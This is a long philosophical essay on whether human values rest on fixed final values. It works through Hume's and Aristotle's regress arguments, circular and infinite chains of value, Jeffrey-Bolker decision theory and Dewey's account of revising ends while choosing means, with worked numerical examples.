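# Do Human Values Have a Bottom Layer?

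## What a bottom layer of values would be

People want some things as means and others as ends. Repeatedly asking a person why she wants something reveals the difference. A woman may want to exercise because it keeps her healthy, and want to be healthy because illness is painful. If asked why she wants to avoid pain, she will probably have nothing to add except that it hurts. David Hume used much the same chain in 1751 to argue that such answers must end somewhere.

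For this runner, exercise is an instrumental value, meaning that she values it because she believes it brings about something else she values. Avoiding pain is a final value, which some writers call a "terminal value", because she values it for its own sake. Health could be either kind of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) goes through a similar chain and allows that a person might simply reply that being healthy is a good way to be. That person's chain would be one link shorter than the runner's. Someone can also value the same thing in both ways. The runner, for example, may enjoy running as well as want its effects.

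When a chain of values stops at pain, no further value explains why pain is bad, but the way pain feels still does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a value that derives from no other value usually still rests on some plain fact about the thing.

If everything the runner values depends on a few such stopping points, and those points don't change, her values have a bottom layer. Ethicists disagree about whether anyone's values are like that, partly because "bottom" can mean several things.

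### Values held as parts of something

Causing is only one of the ways in which a thing can serve an end. A listener who loves a symphony cares about its slow movement, and cares about it because of the symphony. But the slow movement does not bring the symphony about in the way that running brings about health. Playing it is some of what playing the symphony consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) draws the line with a light switch and a sonata: flicking the switch causes the room to light up, while playing one measure helps to constitute playing the sonata. It notes that philosophers often count both as means. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, keeps the word "instrumental" for causes, and gives the case of a cook who values a cup of sugar for the sake of the cake that will contain it. (He adds the miner who values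 a canary as a sign of safe air, which is neither a cause nor a part.)

A thing has constitutive value for someone when it matters to her as part of a larger thing she values. In *How Nature Matters*, James uses this idea to explain why people care about sacred trees and other natural things with a place in their culture. He argues that such things often matter as parts of a tradition or an identity, and that calling them means to some benefit misdescribes them.

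The difference determines whether a substitute would do. If the runner wanted only health, and a pill gave her as much of it as running does, she would lose nothing by taking the pill instead. But nothing could replace the slow movement for the listener who wants the whole symphony. The same ambiguity arises when someone says that she wants friends for the sake of a good life. She may mean that friends produce a good life, in which case anything else that produced one would do as well. Or she may mean that having friends is part of a good life, so nothing could replace them.

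### Final value and intrinsic value

Philosophers have traditionally used "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has for its own sake. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this usage conflates two distinctions. One, between ends and means, concerns how people value a thing. The other is between things that have value in themselves, because of their internal properties, and things that get their value from their relations with other things. She argued that conflating the two can lead philosophers to conclude wrongly that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure.

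Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not trade it for a plastic parka that kept out the cold better, and they might list it beside travel or peace of mind among the things they hope to have. So they seem to want it as an end. Yet nobody would want the coat if humans did not feel the cold and fur had no economic or symbolic role. Kagan (1998) took this further in *Rethinking intrinsic value* with the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Although the pen has served its purpose, people might still reasonably value it for its own sake because of what it was used to do. If so, a thing's value as an end can depend partly on its relations to other things, and even on its usefulness.

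Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, thinks that these examples fail by their proponents' own standards. On one common definition, a thing has final value only if it does not get that value from the value of something else. If the pen has final value, it does so because it was useful, and it was useful, in the relevant sense, because what it brought about was good. "Because" is transitive here, so the pen has its value because something else has value, and the definition excludes it. Tucker makes the same argument against two other definitions of final value and concludes that the pen and the coat have sentimental value instead.

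That argument concerns what the pen is worth, and leaves open whether collectors treat it as an end. The structure of a person's values depends on how she treats things. Tenen examines the attitude of treating something as an end and finds no easy outward sign of it. Strong feeling is not a reliable sign, since people get angry when a car breaks down even if they want it only for transport. Irreplaceability is not reliable either. In one of his cases, Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. She cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, yet no other ring would do. A person can also want a pleasure for its own sake and accept another just like it. Tenen proposes that valuing something for the sake of other things means taking on certain reasons because one wants it to contribute to those other things. An observer therefore has to know a person's reasons to tell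 which of her values are final.

The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) also distinguishes things a person ultimately acts on behalf of from things that add value to something larger. A widower may keep his wife's watch for no further purpose, but it would be odd to say that he keeps it for the watch's sake.

The pen also shows that people can value something for its own sake and still stop valuing it quickly. If a museum found that its pen was a replica, most of the people who had cherished it would stop at once. They had valued it as an end rather than a means, and they did so because of its supposed history.

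### Terminal values in a simple decision procedure

A much tidier picture comes from decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, set it out in a 2007 essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He describes an idealised decider that has only four components: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome if the decider takes a given action. The decider works out the expected utility of every action A by adding up, over all outcomes O, the utility of the outcome times its probability given the action:

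EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The decider then takes the action with the highest expected utility. In Yudkowsky's example, the decider's sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it, so the decider gives it.

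The terminal values here are the numbers attached to the outcomes, and the value of giving penicillin is an expectation calculated from them. If the decider came to believe that penicillin cut the sister's chance of living to 0.1, the expected utility of giving it would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and the choice would reverse, even though the decider cared about the sister as much as before. Instrumental values in this picture change whenever the relevant beliefs change.

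An outcome has to include everything that happens. Yudkowsky imagines that saving the sister would somehow lead to a black hole that swallows the Earth. A decent brother would then withhold the penicillin, which might suggest that he had never valued her life for its own sake. The formal version avoids this puzzle by treating "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" as a single outcome with its own number.

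In the simplest version, actions lead straight to complete outcomes, so there are no instrumental values. They return when the decider has to plan through intermediate events. If getting into the car regularly leads to the shop, and the shop to chocolate, it saves effort to aim at getting into the car without working through the rest each time. This shortcut is good only as long as the regularity holds, and it wouldn't hold if the decider got into the car in a way that left it too damaged to drive.

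The essay's claim about instrumental values assumes "a fixed utility function". The arithmetic shows how a decider with unchanging terminal values would behave, but it cannot show that humans are such deciders, and Yudkowsky does not think human values are that tidy. He writes that "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief to the person who holds them, even though that person may want the ban only to save lives. People can sometimes work out which of their values serve others by asking themselves what they would choose in invented dilemmas, but he considers this error-prone and doubts that the mind even stores how it came to hold its values.

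### Reasons, causes and revision

That history, what a value is for, and how firmly a person holds it are separate matters, so a person's values can be ranked in three ways.

The order of reasons places a value below those a person holds for its sake, so her final values, which she holds for their own sake, are at the bottom. The order of causes places a value or drive below those it produced, in evolution or during her life, so whatever came first and gave rise to the others is at the bottom. The order of revision ranks values by how much would have to change before she gave them up, and at the bottom are those she would keep through almost anything. The limiting case is what the economist Amartya Sen called a basic value judgment, which a person would keep under any conceivable change in her factual beliefs.

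Ordinary cases show that someone's oldest values need not be both their final ones and the hardest to change, although everyday talk about "deepest" values tends to merge the three.

Babies like sweet things from birth. The usual explanation is that sweetness signalled energy-rich food, so natural selection favoured animals that sought it. Very little in a person's life comes earlier in the chain of causes, and she also wants the taste for its own sake. Yet a dentist's warning can be enough to make an adult stop putting sugar in her tea. She may enjoy sweetness as much as ever, but she has readily stopped choosing her drinks for it.

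Friendship can show the opposite pattern. Suppose two women begin sharing a car to work because petrol is expensive. Ten years later, one has moved to the other end of the country, and the other spends six hours on a train to visit her. Their friendship comes late in the order of causes, since it grew out of a wish to save money, but it is a final value in the order of reasons, because no saving or other benefit explains the train journey. The philosopher William Frankena includes friendship, along with love and cooperation, in his list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces.

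A value that resists new information may be only a rule of thumb, so stubbornness is poor evidence that a value is final. People store such rules so that they need not repeat the reasoning behind them, and new information about that reasoning can therefore leave the rule unchanged. For example, a man always reaches the airport three hours before his flight, solely to make sure he catches the plane. His daughter shows him figures for their small local airport, where ninety minutes is ample. He accepts the figures but still arrives three hours early for his next flight. The idealised decider would have valued arriving so early less as soon as the belief changed. *Instrumental Rationality* has a sharper example, of a man whose strongest desire is for health but who intends, out of habit, to smoke.

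### The layered, coherence and process views

Answers to the question whether human values have a bottom layer fall roughly into three families, and they start from different orders.

On the layered view, some final values are fixed and all other values derive from them. This is primarily a claim about reasons, that repeatedly asking "why do you want that?" always leads to a final value. It is also a claim about revision, that final values stay fixed while the values derived from them change with belief. Yudkowsky's idealised decider is a clear model of this view. The two claims need separate support because a person can value something as an end and still stop valuing it after learning one new fact, as the replica pen example shows.

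On the coherence view, values support one another, so a person can revise any of them in light of the rest. The view is mainly about which values can change which others. Someone who holds it can agree that on a given day the runner's answers stop at avoiding pain, and still hold that she could revise that value because of ones that depend on it. Suppose the runner takes up marathons and comes to care about endurance and the people she trains with. She may conclude that avoiding pain matters less than she used to think. She would then have revised a final value because of other values, some of which began as means to health.

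The process view is about the order of causes. It holds that a person's values are the current products of learning, history and reflection, and that only the process that produces them lasts. The bottom layer, if there is one, produces values but need not be something the person values. John Dewey's pragmatism is partly like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought it a mistake to look for a timeless list of ends, because the solution to one problem becomes the source of the next and an end in one setting is a means in another.

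The two views start from different orders, so they are compatible on some points. A defender of the process view can accept that a person's values form layers at any one moment, and a defender of the layered view can accept that evolution and upbringing put the bottom layer there. They disagree about revision, particularly whether a final value can change once a person has it, and what could change it.

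## The argument that reasons for valuing must end somewhere

The layered view is true only if the runner's answers come to an end. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argued that they must. Aristotle made a similar argument near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, about two thousand years earlier.

### Hume's and Aristotle's versions

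Hume's premise is that a chain of wanting one thing for the sake of another cannot go on forever. He concludes that anyone who wants something as a means must want at least one thing for its own sake. He then argues that this final want must come from feeling, because reasoning only shows people how to get what they want.

Hume asserts that an endless series is impossible but doesn't explain why. His example also branches, rather than forming a single chain from exercise through health to pain. The man in it might also say that he needs health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, so one branch ends at pain and the other at pleasure. In the next paragraph, Hume adds virtue, which he thinks people also want for its own sake.

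Aristotle packed his version into one sentence, and commentators still disagree about how its parts fit together. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, separates them roughly like this:

- There is some end that we want because of itself, and we want everything else because of it.
- We do not choose everything because of something else.
- If we did, our choosing would go on without limit, and our desire would be "empty and futile".
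- So this end is the best good.

The third statement gives a reason against endless chains that Hume leaves out. If the runner wanted each thing only for the sake of the next, without end, all her wanting would be pointless. This shows that such a life would be futile, but somebody might still lead it. Wedin, an earlier commentator whose reading Vranas develops, thought the claim that our desires are not empty would convince hardly anyone who was not already virtuous.

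### From every chain to a single end

Several philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, have accused Aristotle of a simple logical mistake. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, sets out to acquit him, and explains the charge with an example about fathers. All fathers have a child, but it doesn't follow that there is one child whom all fathers have. Similarly, every chain of reasons might end in something without there being one thing in which every chain ends. If Pxy means "we pursue x because of y", the mistake would be to move from the first of these lines to the second:

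∀x ∃y Pxy (for everything we pursue, there is something because of which we pursue it)

∃y ∀x Pxy (there is something because of which we pursue everything)

Suppose the runner also sings in a choir, simply because she loves singing. Her reasons for running stop at avoiding pain, while her reasons for going to choir practice stop at singing, so the two chains end in different places.

Vranas thinks that Aristotle did not make this mistake. He reads the first two statements in the list as separate premises, which together prove that we want exactly one end because of nothing further, and every other end because of it. Call the end in the first premise a. We want every other end because of a, so a is the only end that we might want because of nothing further. The second premise is that there is at least one such end, so it must be a. There also cannot be a second end, b, because of which we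 want every other end. If there were, we would want a because of b and b because of a, so no end would satisfy the second premise.

The proof is valid, but it yields a single end only because the first premise already assumes that everything leads to one. Aristotle gives that premise some support by saying that bridle-making serves horsemanship and horsemanship serves generalship, and by placing political science above them all. That may be a fair description of how a city organises its crafts, but it is hard to see why one woman's reasons for running and singing should be organised the same way. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, a conference abstract, offers a looser reading in which each branching tree of pursuits has one highest good but Aristotle allows for several trees.

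The layered view requires chains of reasons to stop at final values from which all other values derive, but there can be more than one final value.

### Circles and endless chains

A chain of reasons can have no last member without being infinite, because it can go round in a circle. Suppose a man works to pay for his holidays and takes holidays to stay fit for work. He has only two ends, yet he can always give a further reason for what he does. Vranas finds that Aristotle's argument doesn't rule out such circles, and lists commentators who seem to have missed this, including Thomas Aquinas. Hume's argument has the same gap, since he rules out only an infinite series.

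Wedin defends Aristotle by pointing out that the *Physics* counts an operation that keeps returning on itself as infinite, so Aristotle may have meant to exclude circles too. Broadie and Rowe, whom Vranas quotes, offer a different defence. They argue that the man could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas answers that a circle can include something the person also wants for its own sake. If the man enjoys his holidays, he wants them both for themselves and for the sake of his work, so his life is no longer futile. But his reasons still have no end point, because he wants each thing partly for the sake of the other.

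So a final value need not end a chain of reasons, since the runner may enjoy running and also want its effects. Aristotle wrote that people choose honour, pleasure, understanding and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. If all of a person's final values served one another in this way, her reasons would have no lowest layer, even though she wanted many things for their own sake.

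Endless chains are harder to find in real life. Nobody can store an infinite list of wants, but a simple rule could generate one. For example, an investor might want each million only to make the next. Most people would suspect that he enjoys making money, or that he has stopped asking himself what it is for.

### What the arithmetic allows

Hume gave no reason for ruling out an endless series, and simple arithmetic comes close to supplying one. Suppose that a means gets all its value from what it leads to, and that numbers can represent these values. If A gives an even chance of B, and is good for nothing else, then A is worth half as much as B. Now let B also be worth half as much as A, so that the two form a circle:

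v(A) = ½ v(B)

v(B) = ½ v(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(A) = ¼ v(A), which is true only if v(A) = 0. So A and B are both worth nothing.

If each is worth exactly as much as the other, both equations become v(A) = v(B), and any number fits. A and B could both be worth 7 or a million. They could also both be worth −7, in which case the person should avoid them. The circle makes A and B equally good but doesn't settle whether they are good at all. More generally, if A is worth k times B and B is worth m times A, then v(A) = k × m × v(A), so both values must be 0 unless k × m is exactly 1.

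An endless chain in which each item is worth half the next permits values other than 0. If the first item is worth 1, the second is worth 2, the third 4 and the twenty-first more than a million, and the values keep growing without limit. But if there is any ceiling on how much a thing can be worth, however high, every item must be worth 0. Each item is worth half the next, a quarter of the one after that and so on, so its value must be smaller than any positive fraction of the ceiling. If each item is instead worth exactly as much as the next, any number fits, as it did in the circle.

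More tangled networks give similar results. Suppose each thing's value is a weighted total of the values of other things, the weights for any one thing add up to no more than 0.9, and there is a ceiling on the size of values. Let M be the smallest number that no value exceeds in size. Then no value can be larger in size than 0.9 × M, so M is at most 0.9 × M. This is possible only if M is 0, which means every value is 0. The proof might not apply to some things, such as health, which serves so many purposes that its weights could easily add up to more than 1. But in any finite network, values other than 0 still require the weights to balance exactly, as in the two-item circle.

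If value is only ever passed along, then, a set of values with no source is worth nothing, or has no definite worth, or needs values that grow for ever. But a very small source changes this. Suppose that A is worth 3 apart from anything it leads to, and otherwise keep the first pair of equations:

v(A) = 3 + ½ v(B)

v(B) = ½ v(A)

Now A is worth 4 and B is worth 2. The circle causes no problem, and A is worth more than it would be alone.

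A coherence theorist denies that value is only passed along, and might say instead that each value has some standing of its own, which the others strengthen. A defender of the layered view will reply that the 3 in the equation is what he meant by a bottom layer. The coherence theorist can answer that the 3 is only how much the person cares about A at present, apart from B. She may come to care about A more or less after seeing how it fits with her other values. The equations describe her values at one moment, so we can't tell from them which of the numbers will remain next year.

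The other way is to deny that support between values is a transfer. When two witnesses independently give the same unlikely account of a robbery, each makes the other more believable without handing over any credibility. Values might support one another like this. But if everyone knew that both witnesses were guessing, their agreement wouldn't make either more believable. The comparison therefore suggests that values need some standing of their own before they can support each other, which leads back to the first answer.

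Value may not flow only from ends to means, either. If Kagan is right about Lincoln's pen, some value flows the other way. *Can instrumental value be intrinsic?* (2012) treats usefulness as a disposition of a thing and concludes that instrumental value can sometimes be intrinsic. On that account, some of a useful thing's value may come from the thing itself.

### Borrowed value

Aristotle and Hume were writing about what people want. In the 1960s several philosophers discussed a parallel question about what is actually valuable, namely whether anything could be useful if nothing were good in itself. Monroe Beardsley's 1965 article *Intrinsic Value* presents the argument that nothing could, using a metaphor of borrowing. An instrumentally valuable thing borrows its value from whatever it leads to. If that value is borrowed too, something further along must have value of its own, or there would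 be none to lend.

Beardsley rejected the argument, and Conee examined his objections in an appendix to *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness* (1980). Beardsley's first objection was that a useful thing only has to lead to something with value, and that value may itself be instrumental. It is therefore not contradictory to say that there is instrumental value but no intrinsic value. Conee accepts this but doesn't think it settles much, because some plain truths don't follow from definitions. His example is that red is a colour.

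Beardsley's second objection was that people can learn that health is useful without knowing what is good in itself. They see that it lets them get on with what they are doing, and that they have more trouble without it. Conee replies that this shows only that health helps people to get what they seek, whatever that is worth. A crowbar is useful to a burglar in the same sense. This is a good reply if the question is whether health is really valuable. It matters less for the structure of what people value, because someone can look after her health, or save money, without having decided what she wants it for. If someone keeps asking her why, her last answer may be "it will be useful for something", which is hardly a final value.

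Conee also discusses Paul Taylor, who thought there could be a world in which everything good is good only as a means or a part. Taylor pictured practical people who are skilled at getting things done but have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Conee objects that things are not good just because these people judge them good. Taylor's description also resembles the futility that Aristotle complained of, and it fits the circle in which any number works. If 7 and −7 fit equally well, there is no reason to pursue the things in the circle rather than avoid them.

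Conee himself concludes that the answer depends on what "instrumental value" means. In the ordinary sense, a thing can be useful in a world that contains nothing good, because it can prevent something bad. He mentions the Dutch boy who plugged the hole in the dike. If a flood would be worth −100 and an ordinary dry day is worth 0, plugging the hole is worth 100, even though nothing in that world has intrinsic value above 0. Hume's first chain works in the same way, since it stops at pain, which people want to avoid. These chains still stop, so they don't show that chains can go on for ever. Conee claims only that useful things don't need an intrinsic good.

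He then defines a stricter sense of instrumental value that leaves out prevention, so that a thing counts only if it contributes to something positively worthwhile. He thinks Beardsley's opponents were right about this sense, and he offers a new argument for their view. He imagines a world in which nothing is good in itself, but each event in an endless chain is worthwhile because of the next. He then asks what the whole collection of worthwhile effects is worth. We should not count the same value twice. If a dull errand makes a good party possible, the two together add only the value of the party. So we should leave out the value that each event has as a cause, since the collection already includes its effect. That leaves only intrinsic value, and by assumption there isn't any. The collection is worth nothing, so no event can get value by contributing to it.

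The rule against double counting is sensible, but it has an odd result here. Suppose each event in the chain is worth 5. By Conee's rule, the first ten events are together worth 5, because nine of them count only as causes of other events in the group, while the tenth has its effect outside it. The first thousand events are also worth 5. Yet the whole chain is worth 0, because every event now has its effect in the group. Someone who believes in endless chains could say that the whole should be worth 5 as well. Conee could reply that the tenth event only ever derived its value from the eleventh. They would then be arguing about whether value can be derived from one event after another forever, which is roughly the question Beardsley started with.

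In *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, Tanner (2007) argues more modestly that the regress shows people need the idea of intrinsic value to think about moral value, but does not prove that anything has such value.

### Preferences with no lowest outcomes

Gilbert Harman, the third philosopher Conee discusses, thought the regress argument relied on a hidden assumption that some things have a basic value, and that the total value of anything else is the sum of these basic values, each weighted by how probable the thing makes it. If every basic value is 0, all the totals are 0 too. But Harman doubted that such basic values exist.

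Yudkowsky's idealised decider has something very like them, in the numbers that it attaches to complete outcomes. Another version of decision theory does without them. It comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, and it gives a number called a desirability to any proposition that the person thinks might be true. "My sister visits on Saturday" is one such proposition, and so is the vaguer "my sister visits this weekend". The main rule concerns two propositions, A and B, that cannot both be true. The desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable they are:

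des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose that the sister will come for one day at most. The probability that she comes on Saturday is 0.1, and a Saturday visit has desirability 4. The probability that she comes on Sunday is 0.3, and a Sunday visit has desirability 1, because the host has to work that evening. The desirability of a visit this weekend is then

(0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75

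The result is nearer to 1 than to 4 because Sunday is three times as likely.

The same rule applies when a proposition is divided into more detailed ones. A Saturday visit might be dry or wet. If these are equally likely and have desirabilities 6 and 2, their average is 4, which is the desirability of the Saturday visit. A dry Saturday visit might include a walk or not, and the walk might go by the river or through the woods. Bolker's mathematics assumes that every proposition with nonzero probability can be divided again, so the dividing never reaches complete outcomes from which everything else gets its value. The host has a desirability for each proposition at each level of detail, and the theory requires only that these desirabilities all agree with the averaging rule.

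If she decides that a weekend visit is worth 2 rather than 1.75, the averaging rule requires another number to change too. She could raise Saturday from 4 to 5, raise Sunday from 1 to about 1.33, or revise the probabilities. If she changes Saturday, she will also have to adjust its wet and dry versions. The rule doesn't favour any of these changes or require her to start from the most detailed propositions. This is close to the coherence view's account of how people revise their values.

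Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the theory to criticise a picture he calls reductive utility. This picture assumes that a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical states of the universe, that the agent has a function that gives each state a number, and that a computer could calculate this number to any accuracy. Demski thinks one can reject all three assumptions and keep the rest of standard decision theory. An agent needs to be able to value the things it can think about, but it doesn't have to know how to value whole universes.

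His main example concerns a button. An agent gets 10 for pressing it on any day at all, and −10 for never pressing it. To calculate the value of a complete history, a computer would search through the days until it found a press. If there was no press, it would search for ever and never return an answer. An agent that works with expectations can avoid this. Suppose that it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press this falls to about −3.3, and after two days to −6. The agent can make each of these updates without examining an infinite future. (As Demski says, an agent like this would simply press the button at once.)

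He also suggests that the theory describes people better. He finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions".

A reviewer on LessWrong, where the post appeared, agreed that specifying which descriptions of the world an agent's preferences are about is a real problem. The reviewer thought the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it does not specify a language for the propositions or how the agent should revise their desirabilities as it learns. Other theories might solve the problem and keep utility functions. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs preferences like those in the button example, and pointed out that expectations can be impossible to compute too. If someone picked a computer program at random and pressed the button on the day the program halted,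 no procedure could calculate the probability that the button would ever be pressed. Another reader wrote that the theory didn't match how he made decisions, because he does consider possible outcomes and their likelihood. Demski conceded in the discussion that he had shown only that there was an alternative that might be more useful.

These criticisms mostly concern whether the theory is a good model of an agent. Using it as evidence about the bottom layer of human values raises a further difficulty. Suppose a man cares about nothing except pleasure. He can satisfy the averaging rule with propositions that divide for ever, because the desirability of each one is the amount of pleasure he expects if it is true. Some of the divisions will make no difference to him. If his neighbour's curtains don't affect anyone's pleasure, a Saturday visit is worth 4 to him whether they are blue or green.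 He has a single final value but no lowest outcomes. The theory shows that consistent preferences don't need a set of basic outcomes. To find out whether a particular person's preferences all depend on a few features of the world, such as pleasure, one has to look at those preferences.

### What the argument leaves standing

Nobody can recite reasons forever, so we can fairly expect that at any given time a person values some things without having a further reason to offer. The regress argument shows at most this. A person may value several things in this way, as the runner does with singing and avoiding pain, and some of them may also serve each other.

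The argument doesn't show that a person will go on valuing the same things for their own sake. Vranas leaves people and times out of his symbols to keep the notation simple, but putting the times back in reveals another version of the mistake about fathers. A woman may always want something for its own sake without there being any one thing she wants for its own sake all her life. At fifteen she may want to be popular, and at fifty she may care about her garden and hardly think about popularity.

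This would not have surprised Hume, who describes in the same appendix how flattery and a long career of crime hardened the emperor Nero against feelings that other people have. Hume did think that our basic likes and dislikes come from the way humans are made, which would keep many of them fairly constant. But that is a claim about human nature and needs its own evidence, because the regress argument would work just as well for creatures whose final values changed every week.

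A person can have reasons against a value even if she has no reason for it. Someone may love gossip for its own sake and be unable to say why. If she then learns that her stories got a colleague fired, her other values give her a reason to care less about gossip. Philosophers who favour reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until they fit together, think that any value could face an objection of this kind. Dewey went further and held that people also revise their ends as they work out how to achieve them.

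## Revising ends while working out the means

John Dewey (1859–1952) argued that a person who chooses a goal does not fully know what she is choosing until she has looked at the means of reaching it. He made this argument in essays from the 1910s onwards and again in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). It conflicts with a common description of planning, in which someone decides what she wants and then looks for the best way to get it. If Dewey was right, a person could change her final values, the ones at which her reasons stop, just by trying to act on them.

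### Prizing and appraising

The verb "to value" covers two activities, which Dewey called prizing and appraising. A man who dotes on his old dog prizes it, and an auctioneer who examines a painting and names a price appraises it. To prize a thing is to behave towards it in a certain way, by welcoming it, holding on to it or looking after it. Someone can do this without having an opinion about whether the thing is good. Appraising is a judgment, and like other judgments it can be mistaken.

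Dewey compared this with eating. A man can eat what is on his plate out of habit, without judging that it is food. If he falls ill, a doctor may ask what he ate and conclude that it was poison, based on what the substance does in the body and not on how readily the man swallowed it. In the same way, a diner's enjoyment of lobster is just a fact about the diner. To judge whether lobster would be a good thing to eat tonight, he has to consider what comes with it, including indigestion later.

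The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* has a similar case about a woman who gets stomach aches from ice cream. She could give it up, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. She chooses the lactose-free kind because it tastes just as good and the pills would be a nuisance. With her new preference, she understands what she wants and why. The preference also rests on a prediction that she will be happy with the results, which she can test by eating the lactose-free ice cream.

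Dewey was less clear about how people get from prizing to appraising. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, found him saying both that enjoyment passes "insensibly and inevitably" into appraisal and that people appraise only when something is the matter. She also asked whether the two differ in kind. If they do, each person might have a stock of likings unaffected by judgment, which would be a natural place to look for a bottom layer. Some of Dewey's earlier essays read as if they do. In a late footnote, which Eames quotes, he admitted that he had separated the two too sharply and said that they are phases of one development. An adult's liking for ice cream may therefore already reflect earlier judgments. Eames thought this created a new problem. If appraising differs from prizing only in degree, every appraisal might be just another liking,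 and it would be hard to say why anyone should trust it more than the liking they started with.

### The walker at the ditch

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Dewey's account of means and ends with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She wonders whether to jump it or bridge it, so she checks how wide it is and whether there is a log nearby. She finds a log and the narrowest part of the ditch, which gives her a complete plan. But the log is thin at one end, her balance is poor and a fall would injure her badly. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the other side, so she decides she doesn't much want to get to the lake after all.

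Dewey would call reaching the lake her end-in-view, an aim that guides her for now and that she may drop because of what she finds out. She has to judge the whole course of action, including the log, the risk and the bear. Dewey thought it irrational to settle on an end before finding out what reaching it would require and what would follow from it.

This is good advice, but the example is weak evidence that final values change. Yudkowsky's idealised decider, whose utility function never changes, would also turn back, just as it would withhold the penicillin if it came to believe the drug did harm. The walker may value the lake as much as before and have changed only her estimate of the risk.

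We could find out more by coming back a week later, when the bear has gone and somebody has built a footbridge. If the walker crosses it happily, she cared about the lake all along and had only given up a plan. If she no longer wants to go there, her end has changed. One objection to Dewey is that he confuses a goal with the plan for achieving it, and in the first case the objection would be right. He also made the stronger claim that people prize a thing less when they discover getting it would take too much effort or sacrifice. That surely happens sometimes, but people also go on longing for things they have sensibly decided not to pursue.

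### The buyer of the suit

Dewey's example is a man buying a suit, who compares the suits for price, durability, style and pattern. He has to work out how much cheapness matters this time, and what he learns about the suits affects the answer. If he discovers that the cheap one is made of poor cloth, its low price will count for less. If he had already decided that only cheapness mattered, he would take the cheapest suit and have nothing to deliberate about.

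It is natural to reply that the man brings his priorities into the shop and merely applies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this by supposing that he usually puts durability and cheapness ahead of style, but needs this suit for job interviews. Some invented numbers show what difference that could make. Let a sturdy suit score 8 for durability, 9 for cheapness and 3 for style, and let a smart one score 4, 2 and 9. With his usual weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the totals are

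sturdy: 0.4 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.0

smart: 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.5

If he decides that interviews call for weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sturdy suit's score falls to 4.7 and the smart one's rises to 7.1. Dewey's point is that the man arrives at the new weights while choosing. He can't rely on his old weights, which suited other occasions, to decide what to do on this one.

A defender of the layered view can explain most of this easily. The man wants a better job, and he cares about style because he thinks it will help him get one. That makes style an instrumental value, and such values ought to change with circumstances.

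The encyclopedia adds a detail that is harder to explain in this way. The man expects to care more about style once he has the job and the salary, so he has to choose between a suit he likes now and one he expects to like later. If he buys for his later taste, he gives weight to a preference he doesn't yet have. A fixed utility function could include a wish to satisfy his future preferences and specify how much that wish counts against his present ones. But he may never have thought about this before, and nothing in his existing values may settle it. In that case he has to create a priority. This shows that deliberation can fill gaps in a person's values, although filling a gap is different from overturning an existing value.

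### What stays fixed during a decision

The walker turned back because she was afraid of injury, without asking whether she should be afraid. Dewey conceded that deliberation always stops somewhere like this, at "the brute act of holding something dear". He called such things "invaluable", meaning that the person is not judging them at the time, not that they are supremely precious. The man in the shop, for example, does not consider whether to wear clothes.

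But what a person takes for granted in one decision can be the subject of another. After years of avoiding ladders, ski slopes and narrow logs, the walker may wonder whether she worries too much about getting hurt. She will then take something else for granted, perhaps that she wants an interesting life.

Some of her values can still be final in the usual sense of being valued for their own sake. A person can love singing for its own sake while asking whether she should love it. Dewey's claim is about the order in which values are revised, and whether any value in that order is safe from change.

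The claim that each value can come into question needs careful handling, for much the same reason as the claim about fathers and children in the regress argument. If Q(v, t) means "she can question value v at time t", these two statements are different:

∀v ∃t Q(v, t) (for every value, there is a time when she can question it)

∃t ∀v Q(v, t) (there is a time when she can question every value)

Dewey accepted that every decision takes some value for granted, but denied that every decision takes the same one for granted. This is consistent. A person might replace all her values over a lifetime while always taking some value for granted, just as a walker can go a long way while always keeping one foot on the ground. So the claim Dewey accepted doesn't support the layered view, since the value taken for granted may be different each time.

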